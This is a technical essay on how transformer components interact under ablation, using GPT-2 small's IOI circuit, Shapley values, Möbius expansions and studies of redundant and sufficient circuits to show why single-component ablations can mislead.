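Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured interactions between feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a year range such as "1732 to 17". They recorded the gap between the average logits of valid and invalid endings. With layers numbered from 0, ablating block 1 lowered the gap by 0.374, ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is the amount by which the joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops, here 0.216, so each block partly makes up for the loss of the other. Blocks 0 and 1 had an interaction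 of −0.286. Block 1 relies on block 0's output, so ablating block 1 lowers the gap less once block 0 is gone.

The same formula also applies to groups of components. In Wang's copying experiment, the overlap between the main induction heads and the rest of their group is an interaction of −39 percentage points. Wang found a similar overlap in all four models where the main induction heads mattered by themselves. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) applied the formula to components in different layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model and reports interactions too large to neglect.

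### Larger sets

With three components, some of the joint effect may remain even after one accounts for all the pairs. The three-way interaction is this remainder:

I(A, B, C) = E(A, B, C) − [E(A) + E(B) + E(C)] − [I(A, B) + I(A, C) + I(B, C)]

Replacing each pairwise interaction with its definition gives

I(A, B, C) = E(A, B, C) − E(A, B) − E(A, C) − E(B, C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

The signs alternate with the size of the subset, as in the inclusion–exclusion rule for counting overlapping sets. For a set T of any size, the rule is

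I(T) = sum over all subsets R of T of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) × E(R)

Here |T| is the number of components in T, and the effect of removing nothing is zero. Mathematicians call this the Möbius transform. For a single component, I is just the single effect. Adding the terms back together recovers every joint effect exactly:

E(S) = sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S

This equation holds for any model, however nonlinear, because it only rearranges the measurements. It simplifies the description of a model only if most of its terms are close to zero.

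Take an invented model with three components and a margin of 3.0:

| Removed | Margin | Fall in margin | Sum of single effects | Interaction of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 0.0 | – | – |
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| B | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| C | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | – |
| A and B | 0.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 | +0.6 |
| A and C | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| B and C | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.5 | −0.4 |
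| A, B and C | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | −0.2 |

Three of the four possible interactions among the three components are not zero, but they cancel (0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 = 0). Removing all three components therefore lowers the margin by exactly the sum of their single effects. An experimenter who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the components act separately.

Partial cancellation also occurs in the IOI task. The interaction between the name movers as a group and the backups as a group is 0.72 (1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30). Interactions among the name movers total −0.02 and those among the backups total −0.07. Adding all three gives the total interaction of 0.63.

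In the forum post *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris recommend comparing the joint effect with the sum of single effects as a first check that takes little compute. They warn that a difference shows that some components interact but not which ones, and that agreement doesn't rule out interactions, because they may cancel. They also point out that anyone who doesn't measure interactions is assuming that they are zero.

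The cheap check is popular because the full expansion needs a run for every subset, or 2^n runs for n components:

| Components | Cheap check | All pairs | Full expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 12 | 56 | 1,024 |
| 26 (the IOI circuit) | 28 | 352 | 67,108,864 |
| 144 (all heads in GPT-2 small) | 146 | 10,441 | About 2 × 10^43 |

### Why a single effect already contains an interaction

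Even the effect of removing one component depends on the state of all the others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed this with 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each pair had an original prompt and an altered one, which used the same sentence template with three new names, so that no name appeared twice. They tested each head in two ways:

1. They ran the original prompt but gave the head its output from the altered prompt. The fall in the margin is the head's single effect under resampling.
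2. They ran the altered prompt but gave the head its output from the original prompt. The rise in the margin is the head's restoration effect.

If the head's contribution didn't depend on the rest of the model, the two numbers would be equal. The results for five heads, named by layer and number, show how far apart they can be:

| Head | Role | Restoration effect | Single effect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
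| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Induction head | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative head | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 can supply most of the margin by itself, but removing it from the intact model barely reduces the margin because other heads compensate. Removing the induction head, which helps detect the repeated name, does reduce the margin, but restoring it alone has no effect because the rest of the model is still processing a prompt without a repeated name.

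The difference between the two effects is an interaction between the head and everything that reaches the residual stream without passing through the head, including the outputs of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer. It is the pairwise formula with the sign reversed, so a positive difference means the head matters more when the rest of the model is intact. The residual stream provides a route around every component.

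Neither effect gives a complete ranking. The name mover 9.9 falls from first place to twelfth when heads are ranked by single effect. All nine heads that detect repeated names or attend to previous tokens are in the top 26 by single effect, but only one of them is in the top 26 by restoration effect.

### Distance and curvature

MacLeod and colleagues illustrate interactions with a function that multiplies two inputs, x and y. Suppose that x and y vary independently, with averages of 2 and 3, and that on one occasion they are 5 and 7. The output of 35 splits into four parts:

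- The average output is 6.
- Moving x from 2 to 5 with y at its average adds 9.
- Moving y from 3 to 7 with x at its average adds 8.
- The remaining 12 is the interaction, which is (5 − 2) × (7 − 3).

The interaction is the product of the two distances from the average, so doubling either distance doubles the interaction. If the function added its inputs instead, the interaction would be zero at any distance.

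Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version for transformers. Let δ_M be the change in a component's output between the altered and original prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that goes around it. Both are vectors in the residual stream. The difference between the single effect and the restoration effect is then

difference = δ_M · H δ_B

H is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the combinations of partial changes in the two vectors. It measures curvature, which is how much the margin's sensitivity to one change depends on how far the other has gone. The formula comes from moving the component a fraction s of the way from its altered output to its original output, and everything else a fraction t. The single effect is the change in the margin as s goes from 0 to 1 with t fixed at 1, and the restoration effect is the same change with t fixed at 0. Subtracting the restoration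 effect from the single effect and applying the fundamental theorem of calculus twice gives the average second derivative.

The size of the difference is therefore at most the product of the length of δ_M, the length of δ_B, and the greatest curvature in that region. The difference is zero if either vector is zero, or if the combined effect of the two changes through the later layers equals the sum of their separate effects.

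The experiments are consistent with this. When the researchers gradually moved the outputs of six heads from their original to their altered values, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also compared how the two effects rank GPT-2 small's heads. The rank correlation was 0.919 with IOI prompts that only swapped the two names, and 0.509 with three new names. This is a fair test of distance because the task and the model are the same. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. Some larger models had much lower correlations, including 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on the IOI task with three new names.

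Closely matched prompts therefore make interactions small, but they can also hide important components. When the altered prompt swaps the names instead of using new ones, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by single effect, including head 5.5, which ranks second with new names.

Artificial test models can be misleading for a related reason. In 99 of 129 transformers that a compiler generated from known programs, the interactions were practically zero for every component and prompt pair. The compiler stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, so changes in different variables usually have separate effects.

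### Why removing every head does less damage than removing 26

Vaidyanathan and colleagues combine this result with the Möbius expansion to cover sets of components. Their theorem divides a set's joint effect into three parts: the sum of the restoration effects, the sum of each component's interaction with the rest of the model, and all the interactions among two or more members of the set. The first two parts add up to the sum of the single effects. Testing one component at a time cannot reveal the third part.

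They measured a large example in GPT-2 small by replacing heads' outputs with those from the altered prompts:

| Heads replaced | Number of heads | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| The IOI circuit | 26 | 4.75 |
| All other heads | 118 | 1.44 |
| All heads | 144 | 3.68 |

Replacing the 26 heads of the circuit caused an average loss of 4.75, and replacing the other heads caused an average loss of 1.44. Replacing all the heads together caused an average loss of 3.68, less than replacing the circuit alone, and it also did less damage in 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The two separate losses add up to 6.19, and the measured interaction between the groups is −2.52, which accounts for the combined loss to within a rounding error of 0.01.

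Replacing the other 118 heads therefore lowers the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been replaced. A plausible reason is that once every head processes the altered prompt, none of them carries information about which of the original names is right. If the intact margin is close to the 3.56 that Wang, Variengien and colleagues measured, replacing every head lowers it by 3.68 and leaves the two names almost tied. Replacing only the circuit would put "John" ahead by about 1.2, because the remaining heads still process the original prompt and favour the wrong name without the circuit.

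The figure of 1.44 is also a measure of the circuit's faithfulness, but it conceals an interaction that is larger than the figure itself.

### Do the backups interact with the name movers?

If the backups take over when the name movers are missing, each should have a positive interaction with them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured this for all eight documented backups. In the following table, the third column is the head's single effect and the fourth is its effect once the three name movers are missing:

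| Head | Behaves like a name mover? | Name movers present | Name movers missing | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Yes | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Yes | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | No | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | Partly | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | Partly | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
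| 11.2 | No | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that behave most like name movers hardly interact with the name movers themselves. More than half of the total interaction comes from head 11.2, which contributes against the right name in the intact model and in favor of it after the name movers are removed. This seems to contradict the usual account, in which inactive copies of the name movers become active when the originals fail.

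The contradiction is weaker for the group as a whole. *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the same three name movers and found that the average effect of removing one backup rose by 0.056, from 0.046 to 0.102. The eight interactions in the table average 0.13, or 0.07 without head 11.2. Both studies therefore find that the backups matter more after the removal, and they also agree about head 10.6, whose direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They disagree about which heads are responsible. The label "backup" doesn't identify them, because Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave it to any head outside the other groups whose direct effect passed a 2% threshold after the name movers were removed.

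The choice of replacement may explain some of the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* sets the name movers' outputs to zero, so they copy nothing. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace those outputs with ones from a prompt with other names, so the name movers may still copy a name, though the wrong one. If a backup activates only when no name has been copied, a wrong name could keep it inactive. However, *Conditional Co-Ablation* could still identify the backups as a group when it used resampled values instead of zeros, so the replacement probably isn't the whole explanation.

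The studies also measure different quantities. The backups' direct contributions roughly tripled after the name movers were zeroed, but removing a head that contributes more doesn't necessarily have a larger effect, because other heads can compensate for its loss too. Measuring both quantities for the same heads, with both kinds of replacement, would distinguish between these explanations.

A positive interaction can be a sign of backup behaviour, but it can also occur when removing one head makes a harmful head less harmful. S-inhibition head 8.6 and negative head 10.7 have an interaction of 0.630, the largest among the S-inhibition pairs measured. Removing head 10.7 normally raises the margin by 1.25, but it raises it by only 0.62 when head 8.6 is also removed. The sign of an interaction therefore has to be read together with the single effects.

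### Shapley values

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, reduces the expansion to one number per component. One way to compute it is to remove the components one at a time, record how much the margin drops at each step, and average the drop for each component over all possible orders of removal.

In the three-component example, removing A has an effect of 1.0 when A is removed first, 1.6 after B, 1.0 after C, and 1.4 after both. A's average effect over the six possible removal orders is 1.23. The averages for B and C are 1.03 and 0.23, and the three averages add up to the joint effect of 2.5, apart from rounding.

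Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) show in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* that the Shapley value divides each set's interaction equally among its members. Their theorem concerns input words, but the algebra also applies to components. A's Shapley value is its single effect of 1.0, plus half of the 0.6 it shares with B, minus a third of the 0.2 that all three share.

The related Banzhaf value averages a component's effect over all subsets of the others with equal weight. It gives A a quarter of the three-way interaction instead of a third, so Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the joint effect. COAR's regression would estimate Banzhaf values if each component were missing half the time.

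Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied Shapley values to the components of image classifiers. They chose the Shapley value because it is the only way of dividing up a model's performance that meets three conditions:

1. A component that never changes the result gets zero.
2. Two components with the same effect in every context get the same value.
3. If the performance measure is a sum of two measures, so is each component's value.

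An exact calculation needs exponentially many runs, so Ghorbani and Zou sampled random removal orders instead. They stopped each sequence of removals once the network's performance had collapsed, which made the calculation about ten times faster. They also stopped sampling components that were clearly inside or outside the top 100, which cut the number of samples by about another factor of ten.

They ranked the 17,216 filters of the Inception-v3 network and removed the top ones by replacing them with their average outputs. Removing ten lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty lowered it to 8%, while removing twenty random filters did not change it. The first shortcut assumes that later removals have no effect once the network has failed. This assumption is safer for accuracy, which then stays near zero, than for a margin, which has no such floor and can keep changing.

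Shapley values include the effects of interactions but don't report them separately. If either of two components can supply 2.0 by itself and adding the other changes nothing, each gets a value of 1.0. Two independent components that contribute 1.0 each also get 1.0. *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-convex Games* argues that requiring the values to add up to the total can undervalue components that overlap in this way, and proposes a rule that divides contributions into interactions and adds up only the positive parts. But 1.0 can also seem too high, because removing just one of the two overlapping components doesn't change the total. The first objection applies if the question is what a component can do, and the second applies if the question is what the model loses without it.

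### Redundancy and synergy

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that one signed number per pair is not enough either. Their main example has three binary inputs and an output of 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1. If an experimenter starts with random inputs and restores the real ones one at a time, the prediction improves only when the third is restored. Every pairwise interaction is therefore zero, and the three-way interaction accounts for all of the improvement.

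The result also depends on the starting point. If the experimenter starts with all three real inputs, removing any one does the full damage and removing a second adds none, so every pair has a negative interaction. Expansions based on adding components and on removing them both reproduce the measurements exactly, but their individual terms can differ.

Aghilar and colleagues therefore report three numbers for each component. They measure how much the component helps when added to every possible coalition of the others:

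- *Uniqueness* is its smallest gain in any coalition.
- *Redundancy* is its gain when added alone minus its smallest gain.
- *Synergy* is its largest gain minus its gain when added alone.

They did this for ten IOI heads, using mean ablation on all 1,024 subsets. Name mover 9.6 raised the margin by 0.153 when added alone but lowered it by 1.214 in its least favourable coalition, for a redundancy of 1.37. Name mover 10.0 lowered the margin by 0.235 alone but raised it by 0.783 in its best coalition, for a synergy of 1.02. Testing each head alone would miss both the redundancy and the synergy.

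For each pair of heads, they report the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy over all coalitions of the other heads. Since they add heads instead of removing them, synergy corresponds to a negative interaction in the removal formula. Induction and S-inhibition heads had a synergy of 0.383 and a redundancy of 0.003. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise found negative interactions for every pair of these heads, which belong to successive steps of the same process. The duplicate-token head and the induction head had a redundancy of 0.226 and no synergy, so each could partly replace the other.

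Synergy exceeds redundancy for both the name movers (0.272 versus 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 versus 0.039), although a caption in the paper describes heads with the same role as mostly redundant. The scores are extremes over hundreds of coalitions, so they may reflect states that the model never reaches on ordinary text. Because the ten heads include no documented backups, the experiment doesn't measure the overlap between name movers and backups.

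### When a group is treated as one unit

Grouping components can change their total Shapley value. In the three-component example, A and B have a Shapley value of 2.3 as one unit, but their separate values add up to 2.27. The totals differ because grouping A and B splits the three-way interaction between two members instead of three.

Zheng and colleagues trace such conflicts to interactions that involve only some of a group's members. They propose a group value that counts only interactions containing the whole group. For example, if five words interact, a group of two of them gets two fifths of that interaction. In BERT-large, 74% of the interaction strength involving "mesmerizing performances" came from interactions that contained both words. For "rivaling blair", which cuts the film title "Blair Witch" in half, the figure was 43%.

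This measure is useful for testing whether a group acts as a unit, but it doesn't predict the effect of a joint ablation. For example, if two components each contribute 2.0 and don't interact, their group value is zero, even though removing both lowers the margin by 4.0.

### Measuring all interactions with one set at once

Often the question is narrower, such as how a head interacts with the three name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that this doesn't require the full expansion. For a removed set S and another component u,

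effect of u without S − effect of u in the intact model = sum of all interactions that contain u and at least one member of S

The effect of u without S is E(S and u) − E(S), and the proof expands both terms. Interactions that don't contain u appear in both expansions and cancel, which leaves u's single effect plus its interactions with members of S. Subtracting the single effect leaves only those interactions.

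In the three-component example, removing A lowers the output by 1.4 when B and C are missing and by 1.0 when they are present. The difference of 0.4 is the sum of A's interactions with B (0.6), with C (0.0) and with both (−0.2). Interactions can cancel in such a sum. Removing B lowers the output by 1.0 whether A and C are both present or both missing, although B interacts with both.

Not counting the intact run, testing 141 heads against the three name movers as a group takes 283 evaluations, compared with 567 to measure all the pairwise interactions and 1,135 to measure interactions of every order separately. In the search for the IOI backups, a score based only on pairwise interactions had a detection figure of 0.927, and including interactions among three or more heads raised it only to 0.941.

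## What does a joint ablation result show?

Suppose an experimenter removes two components together and the margin falls by 2. The prediction clearly depends on the pair, but this number doesn't show how the two components are related. Three simple arrangements would all produce it:

| Arrangement | Fall without A | Fall without B | Fall without both | Interaction | Rise when one is restored after removing both |
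|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent addends | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Interchangeable backups | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 | 2 |
| Chain that needs both | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

If two components are independent, each adds 1 to the logit whether or not the other is present. If they are backups for each other, either can add the full 2 on its own. If they form a chain, one component uses the other's output, so removing either one removes the full 2.

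For a single pair, the last column can be calculated from the removal results, because restoring A while B is still missing raises the margin by the joint effect minus B's single effect. Restoration becomes useful when a circuit has too many pairs to test.

### How the patterns can mislead

Real components can belong to more than one arrangement. Suppose half of a margin of 2 comes from a chain that needs both A and B, and the other half comes from a process that either can drive alone. Removing A or B alone breaks the chain and lowers the margin by 1, while removing both lowers it by 2. Independent addends would give the same ablation results, and the same restoration results. To detect the mixture, the experimenter would have to intervene further along, for example by ablating the component that carries the chain's result. Removing A or B alone would then not lower the margin any further.

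Averaging over prompts can cause the same confusion. If A and B form a chain on half the prompts and back each other up on the rest, their average single effects are 1 and 1, and their average joint effect is 2.

A component outside the pair can also hide a chain. Suppose B depends on a signal from A, but C sends the same signal when A is missing. Removing A doesn't change the logit, while removing B, or both A and B, lowers it by 2. The interaction is zero, and A looks irrelevant unless the experimenter removes A and C together.

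Counting flips can make addends look like backups or a chain. If A and B each add 1 to a margin that totals 1.5, the answer changes only when both are removed, as with backups. If the margin totals 0.5, removing either one changes the answer, as with a chain.

Some relationships fit none of the three patterns. In the IOI circuit, all eight interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured between S-inhibition heads and negative heads were positive, as with backups. But the negative heads only do less harm when an S-inhibition head is ablated, which isn't the same as backing it up. One negative head, 10.7, even starts to promote the correct name when the name movers are ablated.

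### Combining removal and restoration

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows that removing components and restoring them can detect different arrangements. It uses a hypothetical circuit in which only component C reaches the output. C needs both A and B in one version of the circuit (an AND gate), and at least one of them in the other (an OR gate).

Replacing outputs one at a time in the original run with their values from an altered prompt reveals both inputs of an AND gate, because losing either one stops C. It reveals neither input of an OR gate. Restoring original outputs one at a time in the altered run reveals both inputs of an OR gate but neither input of an AND gate, because the other input is still missing.

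Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added the ADDER gate, whose inputs have separate effects that sum. They also turned the idea into a method for sorting a circuit's connections. It runs an automatic circuit search once with removal and once with restoration, then compares the two lists:

| Found by removal | Found by restoration | Label |
|---|---|---|
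| Yes | No | AND |
| No | Yes | OR |
| Yes | Yes | ADDER |

The method therefore needs two searches, not a test of every combination. Chen and colleagues first tried it on a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. If x is the sum of the two outputs, the AND gate ReLU(x − 1), where ReLU turns negative values into zero, gives 1 only when both heads are present. The OR gate 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives 1 when at least one is present. With removal, two search methods found only one of the OR gate's heads, and which one depended on the search order or the random starting values. A gradient method found neither. With restoration, all three methods found both heads.

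They then sorted the connections in GPT-2 small on three tasks, including the IOI task. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. Removing two AND connections changed it about as much as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections changed it much more than removing one. Removing one OR connection had little effect, but this is a weak check because the method applies that label to connections that the removal search didn't keep.

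The labels also matched what earlier research had found about the heads. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, as when an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. The three name movers fed the output through an ADDER. This agrees with *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which found that their individual effects added up to nearly their joint effect, although self-repair hid most of their contributions.

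Chen and colleagues also compared circuits with equal numbers of connections. Removing a circuit found with both searches damaged the model more than removing one found with the removal search alone. When they kept only the circuit, both kinds of circuit performed about equally well, which they acknowledge makes it hard to show a practical advantage of using both searches.

The labels depend partly on the relative lengths of the two lists. If the restoration list is much shorter than the removal list, it omits many ADDER connections, which are then labeled AND. If it is much longer, ADDER connections are labeled OR. Chen and colleagues therefore use lists of equal length. The proportions also depend on the search method. One search method found nearly equal numbers of each type, while the other two found far fewer OR connections, so the counts don't show how common each arrangement is in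 the model. Comparing the lists would also label the mixture of a chain and a backup as an ADDER, because removing or restoring either component changes the margin by 1.

### Necessary sets and sufficient sets

Removing a set of components tests whether the set is necessary for an answer, and restoring it tests whether the set is enough to bring the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. In their invented example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a feed-forward unit responds to the combination by raising "Prize". Removing either component breaks the answer. Restoring only the unit brings the answer back, because the unit's restored output already includes the head's effect. A set can therefore pass a restoration test while leaving out components that its members' outputs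 depend on.

Oskin uses a stricter test of sufficiency. He keeps a set of units and attention channels at the last position, zeroes all the others there, and lets the kept components recompute. Nothing comes from a saved run, so the kept components have to produce their own outputs from what remains. His search for such a set has three steps:

1. Start with the top contributors whose joint removal changes the answer.
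2. If these can't produce the token by themselves, find the member whose contribution has fallen furthest below normal, and add the components that supply its input. Repeat until the token appears.
3. Drop members for as long as the token survives, and stop when the set can't lose any single member.

In one trained model, the median sufficient set had 8 of the 46,080 components, while changing an answer required removing a median of 13 top contributors. These results don't conflict, because the first is the number of components that are enough to produce a prediction and the second is the number that must be removed to change it.

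The answer also may not depend on any particular one of the 13 components. Oskin removes contributors in order until the answer changes, so a count of 13 means the answer stayed the same with the first 12 removed together and changed once the 13th was removed too.

The controls show that the sufficient sets are unusual. Eight random components reproduced the token in none of the 115 predictions, and the eight top contributors did so in only 7%. Oskin also moved the sets to other contexts where the model normally gives a different answer. There, the sets produced their original token in 7% of cases, and in 89% they produced neither that token nor the new context's usual answer. So the sets don't simply carry a fixed token between contexts.

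Oskin started with 150 predictions. He excluded the 12% where the model gave the same token even with nothing kept at the position, because those results can't be attributed to any set. He also excluded predictions where the search stopped without producing the token, after gathering an average of 489 components. The median of 8 therefore describes only the predictions for which the search worked, and the excluded predictions may include some that have no small sufficient set.

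The test also covers only one position. Attention channels in the set can still read normal values from the rest of the text, so eight components are not enough to run the whole model. The search checks for the known answer at every step, so it can show that a sufficient set exists but can't predict one.

### Why there may be no single responsible set

Oskin repeated the search starting from random components instead of the top contributors. It succeeded about as often, in 85% of predictions compared with 89%, and the median set size was the same. But the two searches often found different sets. On average, only 31% of the components in either set were in both, and a fifth of the pairs of sets had no components in common.

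An invented model shows how this can happen. Suppose it gives the right answer if A and B both work, or if C works:

| Test | Smallest sets that pass |
|---|---|
| Keeping the set preserves the answer | {A, B} and {C} |
| Removing the set changes the answer | {A, C} and {B, C} |

{C} and {A, B} are each sufficient for the answer. A removal changes the answer only if it breaks both sets, so it has to include C and either A or B. No component belongs to both sets, so the answer doesn't depend on any one component alone. An experimenter who found only one of these sets would be wrong to call it "the set responsible for the answer." In real models, sufficient sets and the sets whose removal changes the answer don't correspond this neatly, because keeping an extra component can also hurt the answer.

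A search that favours small circuits makes the problem worse. Chen and colleagues show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behaviour needs only one input from each OR gate, while the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs only one input from each AND gate. Either search will therefore leave out components that take part in the behaviour, and may choose arbitrarily among interchangeable inputs. When they repeated each search 30 times with different random seeds, the circuits found with both removal and restoration varied less than those found with removal alone.

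Larger models show similar variation. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiplied each attention head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1 while leaving the model's weights unchanged. They trained these gates to preserve performance on a task while pushing them towards zero, so a gate should stay open only if the head is useful alongside the others that remain. They did this ten times for each of four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the range across models for the share of heads whose gates stayed at least half open:

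| Task | Open in all ten runs | Open in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

For syntax, about 70% of heads were useful in at least one solution, but almost none were useful in all of them. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sufficient circuits and that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. Some of the variation may instead come from training that stopped at imperfect solutions. For mathematics, more heads were consistently useful across solutions, perhaps because mathematics combines many skills.

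A model can also retrieve the same fact by more than one route. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process a name before the model can recall a fact about it. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They passed the name's representation through a chosen subset of layers. The skipped layers received values from the same prompt about Bill Gates, so those layers couldn't supply the answer.

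They searched for one path that ends by the layer where the fact is normally available, and for another that can end at any layer. The results cover 2,000 facts for each model, and path lengths include the embedding:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length, main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Average length, alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
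| Average last layer, main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer, alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

In about a third of prompts, the start of the main path also worked when joined to the end of the alternative one. The search didn't cover every subset of layers, so there may be more paths. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether the models use the alternative paths on ordinary text or the paths are remnants of training.

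In the same experiments, the name's representation after the end of the main path was almost always necessary for the right answer but often not sufficient. Replacing it with the one for Bill Gates made the answer wrong in over 99% of cases in both models. Supplying the correct representation only from that point on, with Bill Gates values in all earlier layers, gave the right answer in 56% of cases in Llama and 44% in Qwen. The right answer often also depended on information that earlier layers had already passed to later words in the prompt.

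### Can a component be a cause if removing it changes nothing?

Philosophers have long discussed redundant causes, and *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their work to neural networks. Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. On this view, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second.

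Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at once. Either rock would have broken the bottle by itself, so the breaking depends on neither one alone. This is *overdetermination*. In *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller compares preemption to backup heads.

Mueller writes that ablating components one at a time would find the counterpart of Suzy's rock but miss that of Billy's, the backup. This is true only because self-repair is usually partial. If the backup compensated fully, ablating either component alone would leave the output unchanged, and the method would miss both.

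In a transformer, the top token is much easier to overdetermine than the margin, because a token can lose some support and still have the highest logit. If two heads both write support for "Mary" directly into the final residual stream, removing either one lowers the margin unless the scale or another component makes up for the loss. Without such compensation, the heads can overdetermine the margin only by acting through something nonlinear, such as a later unit that either head can drive to its maximum.

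In 2024, Mueller knew of no group of components in a large language model that simultaneously overdetermined an effect, and noted that the effects of multiple causes in neural networks usually add. Oskin argues that some top tokens are overdetermined, and his non-overlapping sets of components suggest this. But each set produced its token while all other components at that position were zeroed, including those that opposed the token. The evidence would be stronger if both sets supported the token in the intact model, and if the model still predicted the token after either set was removed but not after both were.

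There is a good case for calling a component a cause even when removing it changes nothing. If two rocks are thrown at a bottle and either alone would have broken it, taking away one rock doesn't save the bottle, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. Lewis also held that an effect need not depend directly on its cause, because a cause can act through a chain of events that each depend on the one before.

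Mueller gives an example of how Pythia-70M continues numbered lists. An earlier study had found an internal feature that promotes the next item in a sequence. Its search kept only features that affected the output, and it found none that affected this feature. When Mueller searched for features that affect the sequence feature, the results included detectors for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. An explanation of how the model continues a list would be incomplete without them.

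The case against counting every local influence as a cause is that a local influence may make no difference to the outcome. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker, but it would be strange to say that the boulder caused the survival. The first-layer head in GELU-4L is a partial analogy, because its output leads later heads to erase most of that output. Counting every local influence would also make explanations too large to read. Mueller accepts that researchers who want to edit or prune a model may need only the components that affect its output.

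Both answers are reasonable because they address different questions. If we ask what would change without the component, a component whose removal has no effect is not a cause. If we ask how the model produced this answer, we also need to know whether the component was supporting the answer in the intact run. An active duplicate helped produce the answer, but a dormant backup did not, even if removing it matters once the main component is gone. Hochman's alternative paths count as dormant backups if the models don't use them on ordinary text.

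### When a small change in the prompt changes what is needed

A component can be dispensable on one prompt and essential on a nearly identical one. A small experiment posted on a forum gave Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat a list of four fruits, "Peach, Orange, Grape and Mango", followed by a count that included three of them. The correct answer was the fruit missing from the count. In the original prompt, the count included the peach, the orange and the grape, so the answer was "Mango". In the altered prompt, "Mango" replaced "Orange" in the count, so the answer was "Orange".

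On the original prompt, "Mango" led by 9.35 logits, and zeroing all 16 attention heads in layer 12 left 92.6% of that lead. On the altered prompt, "Orange" led by 10.72 logits, and the same ablation reduced the lead to about zero.

One possible reason is that the original count follows the order of the list, so the model can produce "Mango" by copying what came after "Grape and". On the altered prompt, copying gives the wrong fruit, so the model has to identify which one is missing. Layer 12 may help identify the missing fruit on both prompts, even though this is necessary only on the altered one.

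The same layer looks more important when it is restored than when it is removed. Inserting its attention output from the original prompt into the altered run closed 79.9% of the gap between the two margins. Restoring head 4 or head 9 alone closed 17.2% each, while restoring both closed 74.8%, more than twice the sum. We would expect this if the two heads work largely as a chain. The experiment used only one pair of prompts, so it can't show how often this happens, but it does show why removing a layer from a successful run isn't enough to prove the layer unimportant.

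### Which claims does each result support?

How far a result can be generalised depends on what the experimenter varied:

| Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a coalition lowers the margin on one prompt | This prediction depends on the coalition as a whole, for this replacement value | Whether each member matters |
| The effect recurs on new prompts, and matched random sets have much smaller effects | The model depends on the coalition for this task, on average | Whether the task needs this coalition specifically, and what happens on other tasks |
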